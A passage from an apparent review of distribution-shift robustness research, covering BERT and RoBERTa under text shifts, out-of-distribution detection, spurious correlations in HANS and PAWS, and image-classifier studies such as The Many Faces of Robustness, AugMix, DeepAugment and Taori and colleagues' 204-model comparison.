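The extra text alone added 0.3 points on each task, while the recipe added 2.4 and 1.6. Data could still have mattered more than these gains suggest. The longer training might have helped less on a smaller collection, since the model would have been trained on the same text many more times, and a change that barely affects ID accuracy could still affect robustness. But comparing RoBERTa with BERT Large can't isolate the effect of data. Even if the data did help, its size and diversity increased together, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

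Nearly half of RoBERTa's pretraining text was news articles, and ReCoRD is also made of news articles. RoBERTa's scores on ReCoRD were unusually stable, which may be partly because the model was pretrained on similar writing. That would be a form of domain contamination.

GloVe clearly shows that training on a large amount of text is not enough for robustness. It was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 3 billion for BERT, yet the model that averaged GloVe embeddings fell from 61.2 on Images to 6.1 on MSRvid. However, GloVe supplies only one fixed list of numbers per word, so a model that uses it must learn how words combine from the labelled examples alone, whereas BERT also learns this during pretraining.

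The pretraining task may therefore be important. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, pretrained small transformers only on the text of the task's own training examples. On 7 of 10 datasets, these models beat equivalent ones pretrained on Wikipedia and books. The comparison measured ordinary task accuracy, so whether the same holds for robustness is still open.

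### Detecting unfamiliar text

A model that can't classify an unfamiliar text correctly might at least recognise that it is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with a simple method called maximum softmax probability. A classifier's last step, the softmax, gives each possible label $y$ a probability, and the anomaly score of a text $x$ is

$$-\max_y p(y \mid x)$$

If a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.97, the score is −0.97. If it gives 0.55, the score is −0.55, which is higher and marks the text as more suspicious.

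The researchers trained classifiers on SST-2 film reviews, then tested whether they could detect text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from a translation dataset. The main measure was the false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95), which is the percentage of film reviews wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the text from another dataset. RoBERTa's FAR95 on the newsgroup posts was 22, whereas random scores would give 95.

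A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that an out-of-distribution text gets a higher anomaly score than a film review. Random guessing scores 50%, and higher is better.

| Model | FAR95, newsgroups | FAR95, average | AUROC, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 100 | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 94 | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 71 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 39 | 42.5 | 83.1 |
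| BERT Base | 35 | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 29 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 22 | 43.0 | 88.7 |

Some older models did worse than chance because they were more confident about text from other datasets than about film reviews. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17 on the newsgroup posts, plausibly because the posts are long. If a model adds up the evidence from every word, a long post about motorcycles can produce an extreme total even though each word is only weak evidence of sentiment. The model did better on short image captions, where its FAR95 was 61.

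RoBERTa lost the least accuracy under shift on the film reviews and STS-B, but its average FAR95 was worse than that of either version of BERT. Its FAR95 was high on the captions (61) and the translation sentences (65), although its average AUROC was the highest by a small margin. Models that generalised better were therefore not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution text, even within one family of models.

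Telling a film review from a newsgroup post is also a fairly easy test. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tried the same confidence score on sets of examples designed to defeat shortcuts that models learn from MNLI. On most of these sets, the AUROC was close to 50, which is chance level. A model that relies on a shortcut can be just as confident when the shortcut fails.

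### Training on wrong labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reported that transformers were less robust than some older models to noisy training labels. They flipped 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb and tested ten models on unaltered examples. Label noise is a different problem from distribution shift in the text, and a model could handle one well and the other badly.

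With 30% of the labels flipped, the word2vec LSTM scored 82.9%, ahead of BERT Base (80.4%), BERT Large (72.5%) and RoBERTa (69.8%). But a separate table of each model's maximum accuracy lists BERT Large at 88.0%, RoBERTa at 88.7% and the LSTM still at 82.9%. The large transformers could evidently learn from the noisy labels, but did not always do so.

RoBERTa's other scores also look like failed training runs. In a task with two labels, flipping 70% of them is equivalent to flipping 30% and swapping the label names, so the two should give similar results. RoBERTa scored about 51% with 70% flipped, which is close to guessing, and 94.0% with 90% flipped. Mishra and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that RoBERTa learns a less robust representation of language, but unreliable training is a different drawback.

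Like the generalisation gap, the robustness metric favours models that start with low accuracy. Over part of the range, it divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy hardly changes scores well, however low that accuracy is. The best score went to the model that averages word2vec embeddings, which was one of the least accurate on clean labels.

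### Spurious correlations

A model can also do well on ordinary tests by learning a rule that usually works but is wrong. In MNLI, a sentence that shares most of its words with another usually follows from it. HANS is a test set where that rule fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. PAWS does something similar for QQP, a task in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Many PAWS pairs use the same words in a different order but differ in meaning.

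Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on MNLI and QQP and tested them on both of these sets:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
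| RoBERTa Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised BERT Base's accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS and lowered it by 4.5 on PAWS. Larger models did much better on HANS but barely improved on PAWS. The gains clearly failed to transfer, even though the two datasets test quite similar weaknesses. The improvement with size on HANS also contrasts with the results for BERT and ALBERT under the shifts tested by Hendrycks and colleagues.

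Tu and colleagues traced the difference to the training data. In 727 of MNLI's about 393,000 training examples, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second does not follow from it. Pretrained models learned from these few exceptions. Among the examples where the second sentence does not follow, the researchers removed those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and with 6.4% removed, most pretrained models were near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

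QQP has only 247 exceptions like those in PAWS, and they are harder to learn from. Models trained directly on about 12,000 HANS examples quickly reached 100% accuracy, while models trained on the same number of PAWS examples reached only around 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, whereas all of HANS was generated from a handful of templates.

The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT Base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss much of that gain.

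### How much of the good result came from mild shifts

Mild shifts explain much of the transformers' robustness. The better older models also lost little on the Yelp cuisines, the MNLI and Amazon results include no older models for comparison, and the loss on ReCoRD was about the same with or without pretraining. But the older models lost much more than the transformers on the film reviews and STS-B, so mild shifts can't be the whole explanation. Transformers also lost a lot when the shift was severe, as from Headlines to MSRpar.

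Later models have also lost little performance under the film-review shift. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned and tested 19 models on combinations of training and test data that were common in published research. On 14 combinations, at least one model scored above 90% on data like its training data and lost no more than 3 points under shift. A model trained on SST-2 lost 0.7 points on IMDb, and one trained on IMDb lost 0.3 on SST-2. In 2020, RoBERTa had lost about 3 points in each direction.

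The tests of spurious correlations did not become as easy. Among Gupta and colleagues' models with at least 85% accuracy on familiar data, the best PAWS score after training on QQP was 50.9%. On HANS, the best model reached 98.9% on one of the three types of example, but no model exceeded about 71% on either of the others.

Benchmark designers responded by looking for harder shifts. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains 13 datasets for out-of-distribution testing. Yuan, Chen and colleagues chose test sets partly because a trained model did badly on them (*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, 2023). A model they trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool sentiment classifiers.

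## The four datasets of The Many Faces of Robustness

BERT and RoBERTa differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference makes a model robust. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled comparison of image classifiers in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They usually started with a ResNet-50, changed one thing about it and tested the result on several kinds of shift. They built four datasets for these tests and concluded that no method they tried helped consistently.

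### Renditions, storefronts, clothes and blur

ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, in forms such as paintings, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The researchers searched for images mainly on Flickr. Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results through a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students then filtered them again. For comparison, the researchers used ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, which they call ImageNet-200.

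ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, excluding mirrored duplicates, all-black images and one class with the wrong pictures. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, so these drawings could make up to a third of ImageNet-R. A method that improves on both test sets has therefore been tested partly on the same images.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted images by whether they keep the fine texture of the real object and found that at least 5% of ImageNet-R counts as natural images rather than renditions.

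StreetView StoreFronts consists of shop fronts cropped from Google StreetView images. The task is to name the type of business, such as a bakery, a bank or a car wash, from a list of 20. The labels come from Google Maps listings, which the researchers matched to the images using machine-learning models and human annotators. The 200,000 training images were all taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of the four shifted test sets has roughly 10,000 images and changes only one of location, year and camera: one has images from 2017, one from 2018, one from the old camera and one from France. The researchers could not release the dataset publicly, which makes the results hard for others to check.

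DeepFashion Remixed applies the same idea to photographs of clothes. DeepFashion2, an existing dataset, records how large each garment appears, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The 48,000 training images have garments of medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, with no zoom. Eight test sets each change one attribute:

- size: small or large
- occlusion: slight or heavy
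- viewpoint: from the front, or not on a person at all
- zoom: medium or large

A picture can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision (mAP). It runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model ranks the garments that are present above those that are not.

Real Blurry Images is much smaller. The researchers searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 photographs. They wanted to know whether ImageNet-C's simulated blur is a good substitute for real blur.

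### What might make a classifier robust

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four methods that earlier work had suggested: using a larger model, adding self-attention layers (which help a network relate distant parts of an image), diverse data augmentation, and pretraining on a larger and more varied dataset.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* also considered three broader claims. The first was that in-distribution accuracy entirely determines accuracy under natural shift. The second was that methods based on altered images do not help with natural shifts, which is close to what Taori and colleagues had concluded from a much larger set of models. The third was that networks are fragile because they rely too much on texture.

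#### Texture bias

The claim about texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50. The researchers chose 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 categories. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture come from different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin.

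People and networks chose a category for each image. The shape bias is

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{shape}}}{n_{\mathrm{shape}} + n_{\mathrm{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\mathrm{shape}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 one of 22.1%. ResNet-50 took the cat for an Indian elephant.

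Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 to almost all the distortions they tried, with blur as the exception.

If this account is right, cartoons and embroidery are hard for ImageNet models because the familiar textures are missing, and training on images with unreliable textures should help. But later experiments cast doubt on both the measurement and its connection to robustness.

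In the cue-conflict images, texture covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested how much this matters by making the background white and gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so many of the textures are apparently hard to recognise.

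Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one kind of information from images at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shape of an object's parts but leaves its texture. People kept 98% and 76%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape. Shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, which might account for some of the drop in accuracy.

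Even a correct measure of shape bias might not predict robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that pretraining on edge maps, which show only outlines, increased shape bias without consistently improving robustness to corruptions. Repainted images might therefore help simply because they add variety. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training, on datasets including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Shape bias did not explain how well the models generalised overall, and models with more shape bias did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

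Hendrycks and colleagues took the success of data augmentation on ImageNet-R as support for the texture bias hypothesis. Given the later work, that success is much better evidence that augmentation helps than that it does so by reducing texture bias.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Training on one kind of image corruption often doesn't help with others, so the study's two main augmentation methods make the altered images as varied as possible.

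*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes three altered versions of a photograph, each by applying one to three random operations in a row, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colours. It then averages the three versions pixel by pixel, with random weights, and averages the result with the original, again with a random weight.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 40, 160 and 90 in the three versions. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the versions average 79. If the original then gets a weight of 0.6 and the mixture 0.4, the final brightness is about 92. A long chain of operations can ruin a photograph, but mixing keeps the result fairly close to the original.

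AugMix also penalises the model for changing its mind. The model sees the original photograph and two AugMix versions of it, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\mathrm{orig}}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the original image. In the second term, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the model's predicted probabilities for the three images, and $M$ is their average. KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

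The developers left out operations that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as changes in contrast, brightness and sharpness. AugMix still lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6 baseline is worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same architecture. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar test with small images, the developers added the parts one by one and found that most of the gain came from the variety of the operations. Random chains of operations cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, then mixing cut it to 13.1% and the penalty cut it to 11.2%.

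DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced along with the new datasets, alters photographs with a broken neural network:

1. Take a network that turns one image into another. The researchers used an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and reconstructs it, and a super-resolution network, which adds detail to a picture.
2. Damage the network's weights at random, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
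3. Pass a training photograph through the damaged network, and distort some of the intermediate values on the way.
4. Save the output as a new training image with the same label.
5. Move on to the next photograph, with a 5% chance of replacing the damage with a new random set.

The object usually stays recognisable, but the images vary far more than rotated or shifted copies do. The tasks the networks were originally trained for don't seem to matter much. The researchers also built Noise2Net, a version that uses a small, untrained network with random weights. It lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for the standard version.

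### Results on renditions

The table shows error rates, so lower is better. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of the usual ImageNet, with about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. CBAM is a type of self-attention, and speckle noise is a simple augmentation that adds random grain. Style transfer repaints training images using the method of Geirhos and colleagues.

| Model | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap (points) |
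| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| with CBAM | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
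| ResNet-152 (a larger model) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table but also the highest error on renditions. It raised error by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 17.2 points on ordinary photographs, so the gap shrank only because error rose more on the easier photographs. Ranking the methods by gap would place it above DeepAugment with AugMix, even though that combination's error on renditions is 15.4 points lower.

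Combining DeepAugment and AugMix is the clearest success. It cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points and left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so better in-distribution accuracy can't explain the gain. Both methods only alter photographs and add no drawings or toys to the training data. The result is a counterexample to the claim that training on altered images never helps with a natural shift.

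Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images lowered the error by only 1.1 points. CBAM, a type of self-attention, lowered it by 0.7 points. Another type, squeeze-and-excitation, raised the error of three larger networks by 0.3 to 1.6 points, even though it made all three more accurate on ordinary photographs.

### The model pretrained on Instagram

A large network, ResNeXt-101, did far better than any of these after it was pretrained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The pretraining cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, whereas DeepAugment with AugMix cut it only to 47.9%.

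Hendrycks and colleagues did not count this as robustness, because ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for this model. Unlike ImageNet, Instagram is full of paintings and drawings, and there was no reason to think the developers had removed them from the training data. This problem is now known as domain contamination. The researchers could not examine the training images, so they pointed instead to pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which had hardly helped.

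That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the Instagram collection was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K. The model's other scores suggest that it learned more than how to recognise drawings. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, was 45.4%, compared with 10.2% without the Instagram pretraining and 11.5% for the model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. ImageNet-A exaggerates small improvements, but the difference is still large. On ImageNet-C the augmented model did better, with an mCE of 44.5 compared with 51.7 for the Instagram model.

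Whether the model's score on renditions counts as robustness depends on what the score is used for. Someone who needs a classifier for cartoons can use the better model, but the 24.2% is little help in predicting how the model will handle a kind of image that is truly new to it.

### Where augmentation did not help

All the models handled new years and old cameras well on the storefronts, and none of them handled France:

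| Error on | ResNet-50 | with speckle noise | with style transfer | with DeepAugment | with AugMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID test | 27.2% | 28.5% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 26.6% |
| Old camera | 28.6% | 29.5% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 28.0% |
| 2017 | 27.7% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| 2018 | 28.3% | 29.5% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 27.7% |
| France | 56.7% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 55.4% |

Error on the French storefronts was roughly double that on the in-distribution test, whatever the augmentation. DeepAugment, the best single method on renditions, made the model worse on every storefront test. AugMix improved results by 1.3 points in France, but it also improved them by 0.6 points on the in-distribution test.

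Hendrycks and colleagues saw a likely reason in the images. French buildings and shop fronts look different from North American ones, but the researchers found no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year. Distorting a photograph of a bakery in Ohio changes its colours and textures but doesn't make it look like a French bakery. The small losses on the camera and year tests are weak evidence of robustness, since those shifts apparently changed the images very little.

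The result was different on DeepFashion Remixed, where no method narrowed the gap between ID and shifted scores by more than half a point. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 mAP on the ID test and averaged 55.1 on the eight shifted ones, a gap of 22.5 points. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised both scores by 3.2 points, to 80.8 and 58.3, so the gap didn't change. Every other method left a gap of between 22 and 23.5 points. AugMix, for example, gained 2.8 points on the ID test and 2.2 on the shifted ones. The researchers concluded that only ID accuracy seemed to matter on this dataset.

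The gain from pretraining varied widely across the shifts, though. Nearly half of the total came from images of clothes that nobody was wearing, where the score rose from 50.5 to 63.0. On the other seven shifts, the score rose by 1.9 points on average, less than on the ID test. So pretraining may have given real robustness to one kind of shift and very little to the others.

The researchers also tried random erasure, which blanks out rectangles in the training images and so imitates hidden clothes. It raised the score for heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer raised it to 43.2 without hiding anything, so the method that resembles a shift is not always the best one for it.

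### Simulated blur and real blur

Every method that reduced errors on ImageNet-C's blurs also reduced errors on the real blurry photographs, and the models ranked similarly on both. The table shows how many points each change to ResNet-50 took off the error. The figures for simulated blur are averages over ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

| Change | Gain on simulated blur | Gain on real blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
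| CBAM | 3 | 2.2 |
| Speckle noise | 3 | 1.8 |
| Style transfer | 4 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 6 | 3.9 |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment | 10 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 11 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 20 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training | −9 | −12.9 |

The gains on simulated blur transferred to real blur, but they shrank, and the largest gain shrank the most. DeepAugment with AugMix kept about a third of its gain, while pretraining and the larger model kept almost two thirds. AugMix looks nearly twice as good as pretraining on simulated blur but about equally good on real blur. ImageNet-C was therefore good for identifying which methods help with real blur but poor for estimating how much they help.

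With only 1,000 photographs, gains of around two points could partly be luck. Blur is also only one of many corruptions that ImageNet-C simulates, so the result doesn't show that its fog or snow is realistic.

Researchers have since built larger tests of real image flaws. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi (2023) tested 100 ImageNet models on 8,900 of these images and found that they performed poorly on the low-quality ones. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took 202,000 photographs under varied lighting and camera settings. Adding this real variation to the usual digital augmentation made a model more robust on both their own test and ImageNet-C, which is further evidence that real and simulated flaws are linked.

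### The scorecard and what it hides

Hendrycks and colleagues summed up their results in a table they call "highly simplified". A plus means the evidence favours the method, a minus means the evidence is against it or there is no evidence for it, and a blank means they did not test it.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
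| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | |

The table gives small and large effects the same mark. Self-attention gets a plus on real blur for a 2.2-point gain from one model, and augmentation gets a plus for 7.0 points. The table has three blanks because the storefront results cover only augmentation, so they can't show whether a larger or pretrained model would have done better in France. They also omit the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which was the best on renditions and blur.

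The standard for a plus also seems to differ between columns. ResNet-152 gets a minus on the clothing dataset because its gain of 2.0 points under shift came with a gain of 2.4 points on the in-distribution test. It gets a plus on real blur for gaining 4.4 points, although its error on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 23.9% to 21.7%. The minus follows the idea of effective robustness, whereas the plus reflects only relative robustness.

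AugMix improved ResNet-50's relative robustness on all six datasets, raising its average accuracy under shift (counting mAP as accuracy). Yet the paper's table gives it a minus on three of them, where the gains were small: 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 2.2 on DeepFashion Remixed and 1.3 on the French images in StreetView StoreFronts. The main conclusion of The Many Faces of Robustness therefore means that no method helped substantially on every dataset, beyond what better in-distribution accuracy would explain.

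"The Many Faces of Robustness" proposes that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model determines how well it will do under every natural shift. The underlying scores support this better than the paper's summary table of pluses and minuses does. ImageNet-21K pretraining and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C by almost the same amount, 10.9 and 11.4 points. On ImageNet-R, pretraining lowered error by 1.1 points and AugMix by 5.0. The ImageNet-C scores alone would not have shown which of the two would help more with renditions such as cartoons.

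## 204 ImageNet models: does robustness to altered images carry over to unaltered ones?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, most of them already public, in 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a few networks. After accounting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to altered photographs usually did not carry over to unaltered images from new sources.

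### The models and the tests

The paper divides the models into 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet, which adds up to 194, not 204. Its appendix labels 88 models as standard. The extra ten appear to be ResNet-50s that the researchers trained themselves, eight of them on parts of ImageNet.

The altered images included 20 kinds of corruption, photographs repainted by style transfer, and adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for tiny pixel changes that make a particular model fail. The unaltered images covered seven natural shifts in three groups:

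- dataset shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust
- consistency shifts: short runs of frames from the same two video collections
- adversarial filtering: ImageNet-A, where the bend at ResNet-50 required two fitted lines

For a consistency shift, the standard score is accuracy on one chosen frame, the anchor. For the shifted score, the model must also correctly classify all the neighbouring frames, up to 20 of them, which look much the same to people.

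On the dataset shifts, the standard models' accuracy rose roughly linearly with their ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy explained almost all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust frames. The YTBB frames come from YouTube, and their categories match ImageNet's less well.

### How robustness to altered images correlated with the rest

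For each model outside the standard group, the researchers calculated effective robustness (the distance above the line) on an altered and an unaltered test set, then correlated the two across models. On ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Even the 0.24 correlation is weak, because a linear fit on robustness to corruptions would explain only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2.

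The table gives the correlations for all seven natural shifts. It uses a second calculation from the appendix, which differs from the first by at most 0.07.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
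| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, runs of frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, runs of frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The correlations are close to zero for still photographs but moderate to strong for video. The paper's summary that synthetic robustness is "at most weakly predictive" of natural robustness is therefore too broad.

A few versions of ResNet-50 show what the weak correlation on ImageNetV2 looks like in practice:

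| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corruptions | Accuracy under attack | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21% | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | 26% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | 30% | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 34% | −0.08 |
| Trained on four of the corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 23% | +0.05 |
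| Adversarially trained | 60.5% | 29.4% | 57% | −0.03 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but the model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still about what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. DeepAugment alone did slightly better on ImageNetV2, which may be a small real gain, but it did worse than the combination on corrupted images.

The correlation of 0.24 is still weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Almost every model was within two points of the ImageNetV2 line, and ordinary models scattered around it by up to about a point. With 10,000 photographs, chance can move a score by a point, and that noise would hide part of any real relationship. The models are also not independent, because 27 of the 86 with an intervention apply the same architectural change, at three strengths, to nine networks. A different selection of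 models could easily give a different correlation.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show that training on an alteration helps on unaltered images. On the released ImageNet-C files, effective robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness ($\rho$) of −0.28 on ImageNetV2. Training another model on changes in colour saturation cut its accuracy loss on images altered that way from 12 points to 1, but its accuracy loss across video frames only from 19 points to 18.

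The relationship can look much stronger without a correction for ordinary accuracy. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), Gu, Yang and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on YouTube videos. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which makes this correction, and got correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The two studies also prepared their videos differently, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

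### Extra training data

Training on more data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several of the natural shifts, and even then the gains were small and unreliable:

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
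| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million Google images, without their labels | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 (BiT-M) | ImageNet-21K | 84.8% | −1.4 |

Noisy Student's 1.1 points of effective robustness mean that its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Some of the other differences are no larger than the scatter among ordinary models. But all four sizes of the Instagram model were 1.3 to 1.6 points above the line, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

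The amount of training data alone doesn't explain the results. The same 300 million images produced one model above the line and one slightly below it, and the models at the top and bottom of the table were both trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

The researchers also trained ResNet-50s on less data. In one experiment they kept between 1/2 and 1/32 of the photographs in each class. In another they kept 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested every model on the same 125. These changes affected accuracy, but the models stayed on the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. More photographs from the same source apparently improve accuracy in general but add no further robustness.

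This fits the idea that data has to be more varied to help, but doesn't test it directly, because no model in the experiment was trained on photographs from a new source. The experiment also used no training set larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra data may start to improve robustness only once accuracy on the original distribution is near its maximum.

### Adversarial training and video

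Adversarially trained models had high effective robustness on sequences of video frames, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because adversarial training teaches a model to classify nearly identical images the same way, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

It also makes models much less accurate. The versions of ResNet-50 can be compared directly with the original, and their relative robustness (the change in shifted accuracy) averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. On average, then, the ordinary ResNet-50 was better at labeling whole runs of frames correctly. Noisy Student was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (2.4 and 7.4 points on the two sets, respectively).

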